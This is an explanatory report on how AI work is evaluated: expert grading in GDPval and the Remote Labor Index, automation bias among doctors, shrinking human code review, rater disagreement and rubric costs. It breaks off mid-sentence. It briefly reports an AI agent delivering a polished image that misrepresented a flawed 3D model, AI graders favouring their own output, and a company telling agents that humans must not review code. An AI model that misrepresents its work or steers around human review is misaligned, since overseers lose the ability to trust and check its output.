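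Experts graded a subset of 220 tasks, five from each occupation. A grader from the relevant occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, ranked them and explained the ranking. Each comparison took over an hour on average. For the main results, every AI system attempted each task three times, and three different experts graded each attempt. Each system therefore had nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 in total.

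The best system at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional's work in 47.6% of cases. The graders' reasons showed that OpenAI's GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, so the researchers instructed it to check how its files looked before finishing. This eliminated black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDF files and raised its win rate by 5 points.

The researchers removed the names of AI systems from the filenames but didn't edit the content, so graders could sometimes guess which system had produced an output. OpenAI's systems often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

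Two experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time. The measure gives full credit for the same verdict, half credit if one expert picked a winner and the other called a tie, and none for opposite choices. Two people choosing winners by coin toss would score 50%, so 71% is only moderate agreement. The experts all worked in the relevant occupation and usually spent a long time on each comparison, so carelessness is unlikely to explain all of their disagreement.

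Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Although that is only 5 points below the rate at which experts agreed with each other, the researchers do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts. It agreed with experts less often on work by OpenAI's stronger systems, which fits other evidence that models favour their own output. Because of the grader's practical limits, the researchers excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from automated grading, including some that needed internet access or a programming language other than Python.

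*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used a newer grader, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to judge GDPval tasks. On work by the model GLM 5.2, the grader matched human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be from about 55% to 84%. The check also treated ties as wins, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 66% for the earlier grader.

### The Remote Labor Index

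In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used human judgement to assess even more varied work. The researchers, mostly from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, assembled 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game development. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours.

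The researchers first tried a detailed rubric for each project. They found that AI work could meet the rubric's criteria and still fall below professional standards, especially in design, where it is hard to write down everything that matters. They ruled out automated scoring because a judge has to open many kinds of file, operate complex software and examine images, sound and video together.

Trained evaluators and subject experts compared the AI's work with the professional's, decided whether a reasonable client would accept it, and gave written reasons. Three people judged each piece of work independently, and the majority decided.

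Unlike GDPval's graders, the evaluators knew which work was the professional's. This gave them a clear example of what the client wanted, but evaluators who expected little from AI could have judged its work more harshly. The instructions partly addressed this risk by requiring evaluators to overlook any minor flaw in the AI's work that the professional's work also had.

A judgement took 11.4 minutes on average, with a suggested limit of 20. That is much less than the hour or more in GDPval, partly because much of the AI work had obvious faults. Some files were corrupt, and other failures included an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Evaluators could stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable.

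The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but that figure alone is weak evidence that they could recognise the same successes. The best agent, Manus, completed only 2.5% of the projects acceptably, and evaluators who reject nearly everything will often agree by chance. If each evaluator accepted 4% of the work, two of them would agree 92.3% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.27. The real kappa depends on how often individual evaluators accepted work.

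Evaluators also compared pairs of AI deliverables, taking an average of 17.4 minutes per comparison. These comparisons could detect progress from one agent to another even when both failed almost every project. Evaluators could choose either deliverable or call them equal, and they agreed with each other 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They chose opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases, so most disagreements were about whether a difference was large enough to count.

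The researchers then checked the verdicts by re-examining every piece of AI work that evaluators had accepted, which was feasible because there were so few. They also reviewed work from 50 random projects and found no wrongful rejections. With a sample that small, the wrongful rejection rate could still be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the share of projects that the best agent completed.

By July 2026, the best agent's score had risen to 16.1%, achieved by Anthropic's Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The evaluation team also tested whether AI judges could replace people. The AI judges ranked the agents correctly but gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the 6.3% it received from human evaluators, and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times its 8.3%.

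In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a building, but the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was flawed. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D model to discover this, and current AI agents are poor at using the software needed to do so. AI judges may therefore be adequate for ranking agents on this benchmark, but not for estimating how much of the work the agents can do.

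Human evaluation will probably become harder too. Mazeika and colleagues expected better AI work to take longer to judge and evaluators to agree on it less often.

### Automation bias

Someone who reviews outputs in everyday use often has less time than an evaluator and no second opinion. She may also show automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output even when she has evidence against it. This can lead her to follow a wrong suggestion or overlook something the output leaves out. For example, a doctor might approve a draft note that says her patient still takes lisinopril, although he told her that morning that he had stopped. She might also forget to add that he is due back in four weeks because the draft omits it.

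*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured the first kind of error. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale while seeing suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

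| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Correct suggestions may have helped the radiologists, which would explain some of the difference between the columns, but the table doesn't show how they would have done without suggestions. The AI product was imaginary, and the researchers chose its error rate of 12 in 40. A more accurate product would give doctors fewer errors to catch, but it might also make them less watchful.

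Biro and colleagues simulated a task closer to the review of draft notes, as summarised in PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary-care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors, and the doctors missed about two thirds of them. All but one doctor sent at least one reply with an error, according to Medical Economics, a trade magazine.

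Those results show how many errors the doctors missed, but not how many they missed because of automation bias, since doctors might also miss errors in a colleague's draft. The sample is also small. The 20 doctors all reviewed the same four faulty drafts, so one unusually subtle error could have a large effect on the average.

The problem also occurs outside simulations and with systems other than language models. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of automated heart-trace readings in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

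### When output grows faster than review

At software companies, AI can produce more work than people have time to review. Programmers normally submit code as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague can comment on and approve before it is merged into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

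The company came close to that goal in ten months, and by then it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled. The company relied increasingly on automated review, and human review became less common and less thorough.

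| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| With human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The shares and the growth in volume together suggest that the number of pull requests with human comments rose by about two thirds. The number with no human review rose about ninefold. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful reading, and they did not read most of the extra code carefully.

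He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after one of their AI-written changes. The reviews the company gave up may have caught few problems. But these measures don't capture defects nobody has noticed yet, service failures, or code that will be hard to maintain. And as with draft notes, an approval without comments doesn't show how carefully the reviewer read.

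This company is an unusual case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target. Evidence from other organisations is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI use, a rate that barely changed after early 2024. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the difference disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very prolific contributors probably account for it.

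In the same data, the number of review comments per thousand lines of code fell by roughly half from early 2024, for both AI-written and other changes. A company that tracks only the share of changes with a human review could miss such a decline. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers report that the volume of code can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. One company, StrongDM, instructs its AI agents that humans must not review code.

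### What makes review more than a formality

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and it names automation bias as a danger overseers should be aware of. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed it. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It is 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by sector-specific safety laws, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

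A legal duty to have an overseer doesn't ensure that she reads carefully. The patient-message experiment gives some support to the objection that everyday review is a formality. However, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live trials, doctors used few of the AI drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. These edits are evidence that the doctors were paying attention, though a doctor can soften the tone of a reply and still miss a wrong dose in it.

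Careful review uses up some of the time that AI drafts are meant to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers analysed 146,000 patient conversations at a large rural health system and found that correcting AI mistakes can take up doctors' time. If a hospital introduces drafts and then gives doctors more messages to answer, the doctors lose the time they need to check the drafts.

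Giving reviewers more time should help. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists time pressure, heavy workload and complex tasks among the conditions that make automation bias more likely, and says that various measures can reduce the bias but none reliably removes it. He and colleagues advise companies to plan for review as they plan for production, by setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly. They also recommend deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. These recommendations are sensible inferences from what went wrong at one company, but the study did not test them.

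Planted errors can show whether reviewers are paying attention. A hospital could insert a known error into an occasional draft, record whether the doctor corrects it, and stop the message before it reaches a patient. If doctors caught 15 of 20 planted errors, the hospital would estimate a catch rate of 75%, though with only 20 errors the true rate could be from about 53% to 89%. The estimate would apply only to errors like the planted ones. Biro and colleagues' simulation shows that planted errors can measure how much reviewers miss, but it doesn't show whether reviewers become more careful when they know about the planted errors.

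A second reader can catch what the first one missed, but the benefit depends on how the organisation combines their verdicts. Suppose three doctors each catch a third of the errors, roughly the rate in the patient-message simulation, and their misses are independent. At least one of them will notice a given error 70% of the time, but two or more will notice it only 26% of the time, so a majority vote would catch fewer errors than one doctor working alone. When the aim is to stop errors, a single objection should be enough to hold a message back, even though this will also delay some error-free messages.

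Extra readers will probably help less than this calculation suggests, because an error that is hard for one doctor to spot is often hard for the next. They will help even less if the second doctor can see that the first approved the message. Few hospitals could have three doctors read every reply, but a hospital could reserve a second reading for messages where an error would do the most harm, such as those that change a patient's medication.

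## How far raters agree under each approach

Experts who judge whole pieces of work often disagree. The professionals who graded GDPval, for example, agreed only 71% of the time. Raters also disagree about whether an output meets a written criterion, even though they are all answering the same narrow question. Experts who write criteria separately disagree about what to include.

### Physicians applying the same criteria

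HealthBench is a set of health conversations with language models, scored on criteria that physicians wrote. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a response met one of 34 shared criteria. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, each a response paired with a criterion, and 94.1% of the cases had exactly two raters.

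The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so they would disagree on 35.4% of cases by chance alone. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore about 0.36, compared with 0.589 for the experts in PRBench.

Raters can still disagree after practising with a rubric. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, 2026), two education specialists rated transcripts of people working on a task with AI teammates. The rubric described four levels of skill at resolving conflicts and managing a project. Even after several rounds of calibration, the specialists' agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.45 and 0.64. They were rating people rather than AI systems, but the work resembles judging the record of an AI agent's actions.

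To find out where the variation in HealthBench came from, Borgohain and Mariathas counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0 and fitted a model with three parts besides the overall average:

mark = average + physician adjustment + criterion adjustment + remainder

The adjustment is positive for a lenient physician and negative for a criterion that few responses meet. Suppose the average is 0.76, the physician's adjustment is +0.05 and the criterion's is −0.10. The model predicts 0.71, so a mark of 1 leaves a remainder of 0.29. Each part's share is its variance divided by the total variance.

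| Part | Variance | Share of the total | Standard deviation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% | 6.6 |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% | 16.9 |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% | 38.4 |

The physicians were about equally lenient overall, so dropping the marks of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 points.

The 81.8% remainder includes differences between responses as well as disagreement between physicians, because the model has no term for the response itself. If both physicians pass a good response and both fail a bad one on the same criterion, the difference between those results is counted in the remainder even though the physicians agree.

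The disagreement rate gives a rough estimate of how much of the variance comes from physicians disagreeing. When two physicians give opposite marks, the variance is 0.5, with the usual correction for a sample of two. If that happens in 22.5% of cases, the average variance within a case is about 0.11, or roughly 60% of the total of 0.18. The other 40% comes from differences between criteria and between responses. At least 20 percentage points of the 81.8% must therefore come from differences between responses that the physicians agreed on.

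### Why written criteria leave so much disagreement

Even with a written criterion, a physician still has to judge whether a response meets it. Suppose the criterion is "records that the patient stopped lisinopril" and the response reads "has not been taking lisinopril because of cough". One physician might accept this as the same fact, while another might object that the patient could have missed a few doses without stopping the drug.

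Clearer wording might settle some of these disputes. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for how each physician applied each criterion, it accounted for about half of the variance previously attributed to the criterion, or roughly 8% of the total, and the remainder did not change. That 8% is the variance that would come from physicians consistently reading the same sentence in different ways.

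The criterion being judged explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed, depending on the method, so most disputes were not about a few badly written criteria. Across seven groups of criteria, the disagreement rate ranged from 19.2% for criteria on expressing uncertainty to 30.0% for those on asking the user for more information. Physicians disagreed more on criteria with more evaluative language, but wording and length together explained only 1.2% of the disagreement.

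Missing information in the conversation made a larger difference. In a separate group process, physicians had classified the conversations in 8,526 of the cases by kind of uncertainty.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only medical uncertainty that more information would not resolve | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

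Physicians agreed just as often when the medicine was uncertain as when it was clear. They disagreed roughly twice as often when the conversation left out relevant information, perhaps because each physician assumed something different. Evaluators might therefore reduce disagreement by adding the patient's age or medication list to the task, without changing the rubric.

Conversations with missing context are probably also the ones where physicians had to judge whether the response asked for enough information. The criteria for that judgment are the most disputed, so they, rather than the missing context, may account for part of the difference. The classification also explained only 3.4% of the variance in disagreement.

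Physicians also disagreed more about borderline responses than about clearly good or bad ones. Some of this difference results from the calculation itself, because the researchers measured quality using the same physicians' marks. When the researchers left out the marks on the case in question, quality still explained 3.0% of the variance.

No physician marked the same case twice, so the data can't show how often physicians disagree with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who re-examined cases of atypia, a borderline finding, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Averaging more marks per case would remove much of the disagreement if the physicians in HealthBench are similarly inconsistent. But if they hold stable but different views, more marks would show how opinion is split, not who is right.

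### Clinicians writing different criteria

Using an LLM grader removes disagreement between human scorers, but the results still reflect disagreement between rubric writers. In the clinical-note study by Shah and colleagues, two clinicians each wrote a rubric for the same visit, and one LLM grader applied both rubrics to the same ten notes from each version of the system. Differences between the two rankings therefore come mainly from the rubrics.

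The researchers also had OpenAI's o3 model write a rubric for every visit. The table gives the median value of Kendall's tau across visits.

| Version of the system | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's and the model's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2. New prompts and safeguards | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3. More structured data | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4. Detection by section of the note | 0.47 | 0.34 |
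| 5. Newer underlying models | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6. Switching models to save cost | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 7. Shorter prompts | 0.42 | 0.42 |

If there are no ties, two rubrics with a tau of 0.55 put about 35 of the 45 pairs of notes in the same order, and two with a tau of 0.38 put about 31 in the same order. Both clinicians' rubrics had passed the test of separating their author's best and worst drafts, so a rubric can pass that test and still rank many notes differently from another clinician's rubric.

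Agreement between the clinicians' rubrics fell when the system improved, although the rubrics had not changed. Shah and colleagues attribute this to ceiling compression, in which scores cluster near the maximum, so the same small scoring errors change the ranking of the notes more often.

Scores from two rubrics correlate less when the notes being scored differ less in quality. Suppose two rubrics score the same set of notes, whose true quality has a standard deviation of 20 points, and each rubric adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 10. The expected correlation between their scores is 20² / (20² + 10²), or 0.80. If the notes improve and the standard deviation of their true quality falls to 10, the expected correlation falls to 10² / (10² + 10²), or 0.50, even though both rubrics are as accurate as before.

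In the study, the margins separating the notes shrank from 17–24 points in the early versions to 8–9 in the later ones, so the grader's inconsistency mattered more. The grader usually gave a note the same score when it scored it again, but about one time in twenty the scores differed by 8 points or more. A difference that large can easily reverse an 8-point gap but rarely reverses a 20-point one. A low tau is therefore hard to interpret without the spread of the scores, and Shah and colleagues recommend reporting both.

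At first, the model-written rubrics agreed with the clinicians' rubrics less than the clinicians' agreed with each other, but in the last three versions they agreed as much or more. Shah and colleagues conclude that the model's rubrics improved, because compression alone should have lowered both kinds of agreement. This explanation is doubtful because they report only one model-written rubric per visit, so the rubrics apparently stayed the same while the notes changed.

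Another possible explanation is that the clinicians' criteria were out of date. The clinicians wrote them after comparing drafts from particular versions, so some may have concerned faults that later versions no longer had. The model wrote its rubrics from the transcript and chart, without seeing any drafts. It would support this explanation if clinicians wrote new rubrics after reading the later drafts, and these agreed better with each other than with the model's.

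Either way, the model's rubrics matched the clinicians' level of agreement partly because that level had fallen. A tau of 0.42 with a clinician's rubric still means that many pairs of notes are ranked in opposite order. Two rubrics can also rank notes alike for different reasons, so even close agreement wouldn't show that the model's rubrics contained the criteria that matter clinically.

### One author's error and many reviewers' errors

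Disagreement between rubric authors affects the final result differently from disagreement between reviewers. Suppose developers want to score the average quality of a system's notes from 0 to 100. A physician writes one rubric, and software applies it to every note. If her rubric is somewhat too harsh or too generous, that error affects every score. If the standard deviation of the error across possible authors is 5 points, the standard deviation is still 5 points after the software has scored 10,000 notes.

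Now suppose a different physician reads each note, with no rubric, and her error has a standard deviation of 15 points. Any one of these scores is much less reliable. But some physicians will be too harsh and others too generous, so their errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent, the error in the average of n scores has a standard deviation of 15 / √n. The two approaches are equally precise when:

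15 / √n = 5, so √n = 3 and n = 9

With more than nine notes, the reviewers' average is more precise than the rubric's. This threshold is the square of the ratio of the reviewers' error to the rubric's, so a reviewer error of 20 points would raise it to 16.

The calculation covers only errors of judgement, but the nine notes might also be unusually good or bad. If the true quality of notes has a standard deviation of 20 points, a random sample of nine adds an error of 6.7 points. The software can score 1,000 notes, which reduces this error to 0.6 points. The total error is then about 5.0 points for the rubric and 8.3 for the nine reviews. The reviewers would need to read about 25 notes to match the rubric.

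The reviewers' advantage also depends on having several of them. If one physician reads every note, her leniency affects the whole average, just as an author's error does, and reading more notes doesn't reduce the effect. In HealthBench, physicians differed in leniency, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points in the share of criteria they passed. Splitting the work equally among ten physicians would reduce the error from leniency to about 2.1 points.

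Evaluators can average over authors in the same way. Averaging the scores from four physicians' independent rubrics reduces an author error of 5 points to 2.5. Writing separate rubrics for each task also helps. In the clinical-note study, the errors in a visit's rubrics affect every draft for that visit, but they partly cancel over 823 visits. A clinician's habits cancel less well, because she repeats them in every rubric she writes.

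### When shared errors cancel and when they don't

An author's error, like a grader's constant strictness, does less harm when developers compare two systems. Usually, though, the error is similar for the two systems without being identical. If the author's errors on them have a correlation of ρ, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of:

5 × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

With a correlation of 0.8, this is about 3.2 points. Independent reviewers would have to read 45 notes from each system to do as well, because their errors on the two systems don't cancel. They could read fewer notes if each reviewer read both systems' notes on the same visit, since a harsh reader is probably harsh on both.

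With a correlation of 0, the rubric's error in the difference between the two systems rises to 7.1 points. This can happen when a criterion affects one system much more than the other. For example, a rubric that gives too much weight to the reason for stopping a drug will favour a system that always states reasons, even if its notes are otherwise worse.

*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect from changing the grader. The study tested 13 language models on financial tasks that required them to look up data with software tools. When DeepSeek V4 Pro replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the grader, the top system's score for correct answers fell from 2.65 to 1.93 on a scale of 1 to 5, but only two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places in the overall ranking. The ranking was bound to be somewhat stable, because software calculated three of the nine measures without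 the grader. Still, the results support comparing models under one grader more than they support treating its scores as exact.

Averaging reviewers' ratings reduces the effect of their individual errors, but not of a bias they all share. If every physician rates fluent notes 4 points too high, the average still includes that 4-point bias.

| Notes scored | Error with one author's rubric | Error with independent reviewers | Error if the reviewers also share a 4-point bias |
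|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 15.5 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| 36 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 4.3 |

A thousand reviewers with the same training could share a bias and so agree on an average that is wrong. Averaging many readers from one of the "schools of thought" in the 1961 study of student papers would give a precise measure of that school's taste. A rubric author from the same profession may well share the bias, so writing criteria in advance doesn't automatically correct it. Patients or other specialists might notice what physicians overlook.

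### One overall score or separate criteria

Raters give one overall score under a holistic rubric and a separate verdict on each criterion under an itemised one. Narrower questions should be easier to answer consistently, but they don't always make LLM graders agree more with human raters.

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds on school essays and on responses to instructions. It used human scores from existing datasets and two graders that are now old, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The table gives Kendall's tau between the human scores and each grader's scores. A range covers the different criteria for an essay, each scored in a separate request.

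| Material | GPT-4o, holistic | GPT-4o, itemised | Llama, holistic | Llama, itemised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essays | 0.437 | 0.362–0.497 | 0.576 | 0.491–0.559 |
| Essays about a story | 0.695 | 0.627–0.673 | 0.700 | 0.630–0.698 |
| Essays about an excerpt | 0.629 | 0.524–0.610 | 0.666 | 0.542–0.680 |
| Responses to instructions | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.470 | 0.445 |

The essay comparison somewhat disadvantages the itemised rubrics, because only the holistic ones came with scored examples. When the researchers added three examples and some context, GPT-4o's agreement with people improved on every essay criterion. For the persuasive essays it reached 0.472 to 0.554, above the holistic score of 0.437. With the same changes, Llama's agreement improved on some criteria and fell on others.

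On responses to instructions, the itemised rubric did worse even though neither kind of rubric in the table had examples. The measure may be part of the reason, because yes-or-no questions produce many ties, which can lower tau even when people and the grader rarely contradict each other. Putting all the questions into one request lowered GPT-4o's tau from 0.464 to 0.167, because the model answered "yes" to nearly every question.

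The two kinds of rubric don't measure quite the same thing. The same experts gave each response an overall score and answered separate yes-or-no questions about it, but tau between their overall scores and the share of "yes" answers was only 0.534. One likely reason is that the share counts every question equally, while an expert may consider one failure serious enough to spoil the response. Weighting the questions would help, but only if whoever writes them can choose good weights in advance.

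On these responses, the graders agreed with people more closely when the people agreed with one another. GPT-4o's tau with the experts' average overall score was 0.792 when all three experts gave the same score, 0.559 when two did, and 0.220 when all three differed. A low tau for a grader can therefore reflect material that people also score inconsistently. The essay results support this less strongly. Agreement between the human raters made a clear difference only for the essays about a story, and for the persuasive essays GPT-4o's tau was marginally higher where the raters disagreed (0.454 versus 0.450).

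People sometimes find it harder to agree on a broad question. In a check of the FinTrace rubrics, pairs of annotators scored agents' records on three criteria, and Cao and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa. Alpha was 0.567 for the overall quality of the final answer, where annotators had to balance accuracy, completeness and clarity. It was 0.709 for the relevance of the agent's steps and 0.979 for whether the steps followed a logical order. Logical order isn't a narrow criterion either, so breadth can't fully explain the differences. The exact figures are also uncertain because there were 30 records per criterion.

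The case for itemised rubrics is stronger when evaluators add up the item scores. Globerson and colleagues also had experts and Google's Gemini model score high-school students' creative tasks, with 0 to 2 points for each item. On 180 submissions not used to adjust the rubrics, the kappa between Gemini and the experts was 0.66 for single items, and the correlation between total scores was 0.88. These are different measures, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much adding up helped. Some improvement is expected, because an item that Gemini scored too high can offset one that it scored too low. An error that affects all the items, such as giving too much credit for long answers, would remain.

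### Keeping only the criteria that graders agree on

Evaluators can also raise agreement by dropping criteria that cause disputes. Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this for financial research reports in *FinResearchBench II*. They took 104 real user questions, collected reports on each one from ten AI systems, and had language models write 14,450 yes-or-no criteria. Three LLM graders, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, then judged the reports.

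The researchers kept a criterion only if all three graders agreed on whether each of the ten reports met it. This left 3,687 criteria (25.5%). They then removed criteria that all ten reports met or all ten failed, since these can't help to rank the systems. Nearly all of those removed were criteria that every report met. That left 2,600 criteria, or 18% of the original set.

To check whether agreement between LLM graders was meaningful, Luan and colleagues had three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, judge a sample of 4,052 criterion-report pairs.

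| LLM graders' verdicts | Pairs | Analysts unanimous | Analysts split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 3,436 | 2,867 (83.4%) | 569 (16.6%) |
| Split | 616 | 245 (39.8%) | 371 (60.2%) |

When the LLM graders and the analysts were each unanimous, the two groups gave the same verdict 98.67% of the time. Agreement among the LLM graders is a useful sign that experts will agree too. But the analysts were unanimous on 76.8% of the whole sample, and keeping only the pairs on which the graders agreed raised that share by less than 7 percentage points.

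The filter also removes some good criteria. The analysts were unanimous on 245 of the 616 pairs that divided the graders. Those 245 are only about 8% of all the pairs on which the analysts were unanimous, but the filter removes a whole criterion if the graders split on even one of ten reports. The graders were unanimous on 84.8% of the sampled pairs. If splits occurred independently, a criterion would survive all ten reports only 0.848¹⁰, or 19%, of the time, which is not far from the actual 25.5%. Many of the discarded criteria may therefore have worked well on nine reports and failed because the tenth was borderline.

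The HealthBench analysis gives another reason to doubt that evaluators should discard criteria that raters disagree on. In that analysis, most disagreement depended on the particular response and very little on the criterion. If financial reports are similar, the filter removes many criteria because they were applied to a difficult report, and it would have removed different ones with a different set of ten reports. Evaluators could keep more criteria by dropping only the disputed verdicts, or by sending those verdicts to an expert.

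The filter may also remove some kinds of criteria more than others. When Luan and colleagues ran the same grader three times, its verdict changed on 10.0% of the criteria about insight and 6.9% of those about following instructions. Small differences like this add up when thirty verdicts have to agree. The remaining criteria could therefore favour what is easy to check over the quality of the analysis, which is what an investor would pay for. Luan and colleagues don't break down the discarded criteria by kind, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

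The analysts judged whether reports met the criteria, but not whether the criteria were worth having. Luan and colleagues call the final set "gold", by which they mean reproducible and informative. They don't claim to have proved each criterion correct. The second filter, which removed easy criteria, lowered the best system's pass rate from 69.95% to 58.58% and widened the gap between first and last place from 25.6 to 36.4 points, without changing the order of the systems. The final scores are useful for ranking the systems, but a pass rate of 58.58% doesn't mean that the best system's reports were 58.58% adequate, because the rate depends on which criteria were kept.

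## What each approach costs

Using more rubric authors, more reviewers or larger samples makes a score more reliable but takes more expert time. Experts do most of their work before scoring starts when they write fixed criteria, whereas per-output review needs their time for every output. Which approach takes less expert time depends mainly on how many outputs the developers want to score.

### A cost model

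The cost of each approach for N outputs is roughly:

fixed criteria = A + U + sN

review = mrN

A is the cost of writing and testing the criteria. U is the cost of upkeep, such as repairing criteria when the system changes. An LLM grader charges s to score one output. On the review side, r is the cost of one expert reading one output, and m is the number of experts who read each output. The two costs are equal when:

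N = (A + U) / (mr − s)

Suppose a physician spends 20 hours writing a rubric at $100 an hour, for a total of $2,000. Grading each note against the rubric costs 5 cents, while a 3-minute physician review costs $5. Without upkeep, the rubric breaks even at 2,000 / 4.95, or about 404 notes. Spending $500 on upkeep raises that to 505. If every note needed a second reviewer, the break-even point without upkeep would fall to 201.

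If reviewers mark from a written rubric, someone has to write that rubric too. Both approaches then include the cost of writing it, so automated scoring recovers its remaining setup cost after only a few outputs.

### The hours behind the clinical-note rubrics

The twenty clinicians in the study by Shah and colleagues worked 919 hours over five months and produced 3,108 accepted rubrics. That is 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric, or about $29.50 at the $100 an hour the researchers assume. The time covers the whole procedure, including work on rubrics that failed the acceptance test. It also covers onboarding and training, according to a companion paper by Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*.

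OpenAI's o3 wrote 823 rubrics for about $14 in total, or $0.02 each. The researchers describe this as a thousandfold saving, but it applies only to writing the rubrics. The clinicians' time was worth $91,900, and computing cost $25,334 in total, mostly for drafting and scoring notes, according to the companion paper. Using only model-written rubrics would have cut the total bill by about 78%. The rubrics would also have been worse, because models often miss criteria that experts consider important.

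Each version of the system produced ten notes for each of 823 visits, or 8,230 outputs, so the seven versions produced 57,610. The 919 hours come to 6.7 minutes per output when spread over the first version alone and about 57 seconds when spread over all seven.

These times exclude the cost of scoring, which was small. The companion paper lists $10,000 for rubric scoring, about 17 cents per output, or the cost of six seconds of a clinician's time. Elsewhere the paper attributes $10,000 to OpenAI's models, so it is uncertain how the spending was split between drafting and scoring. Even the full $25,000 would be 43 cents per output.

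The researchers also needed only 1,646 of the accepted rubrics that the clinicians wrote, so nearly half were not used in scoring. At 17.7 minutes each, writing only the rubrics they used would have taken about 486 hours, or 30 seconds per output when spread over the outputs from seven versions.

If a clinician could review a note in 3 minutes, reading every output would take 412 hours for one version of the system and 2,881 hours for seven. With scoring at 17 cents per output, the rubrics would break even with clinician review at about 19,000 outputs, during the third version. On this comparison, Shah and colleagues are right that physician review can't keep up with repeated changes to a system.

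### Reviewing a sample

Developers who want to know how well a version performs on average don't need a clinician to read all 8,230 notes. To estimate the share of acceptable notes to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, they need a random sample of:

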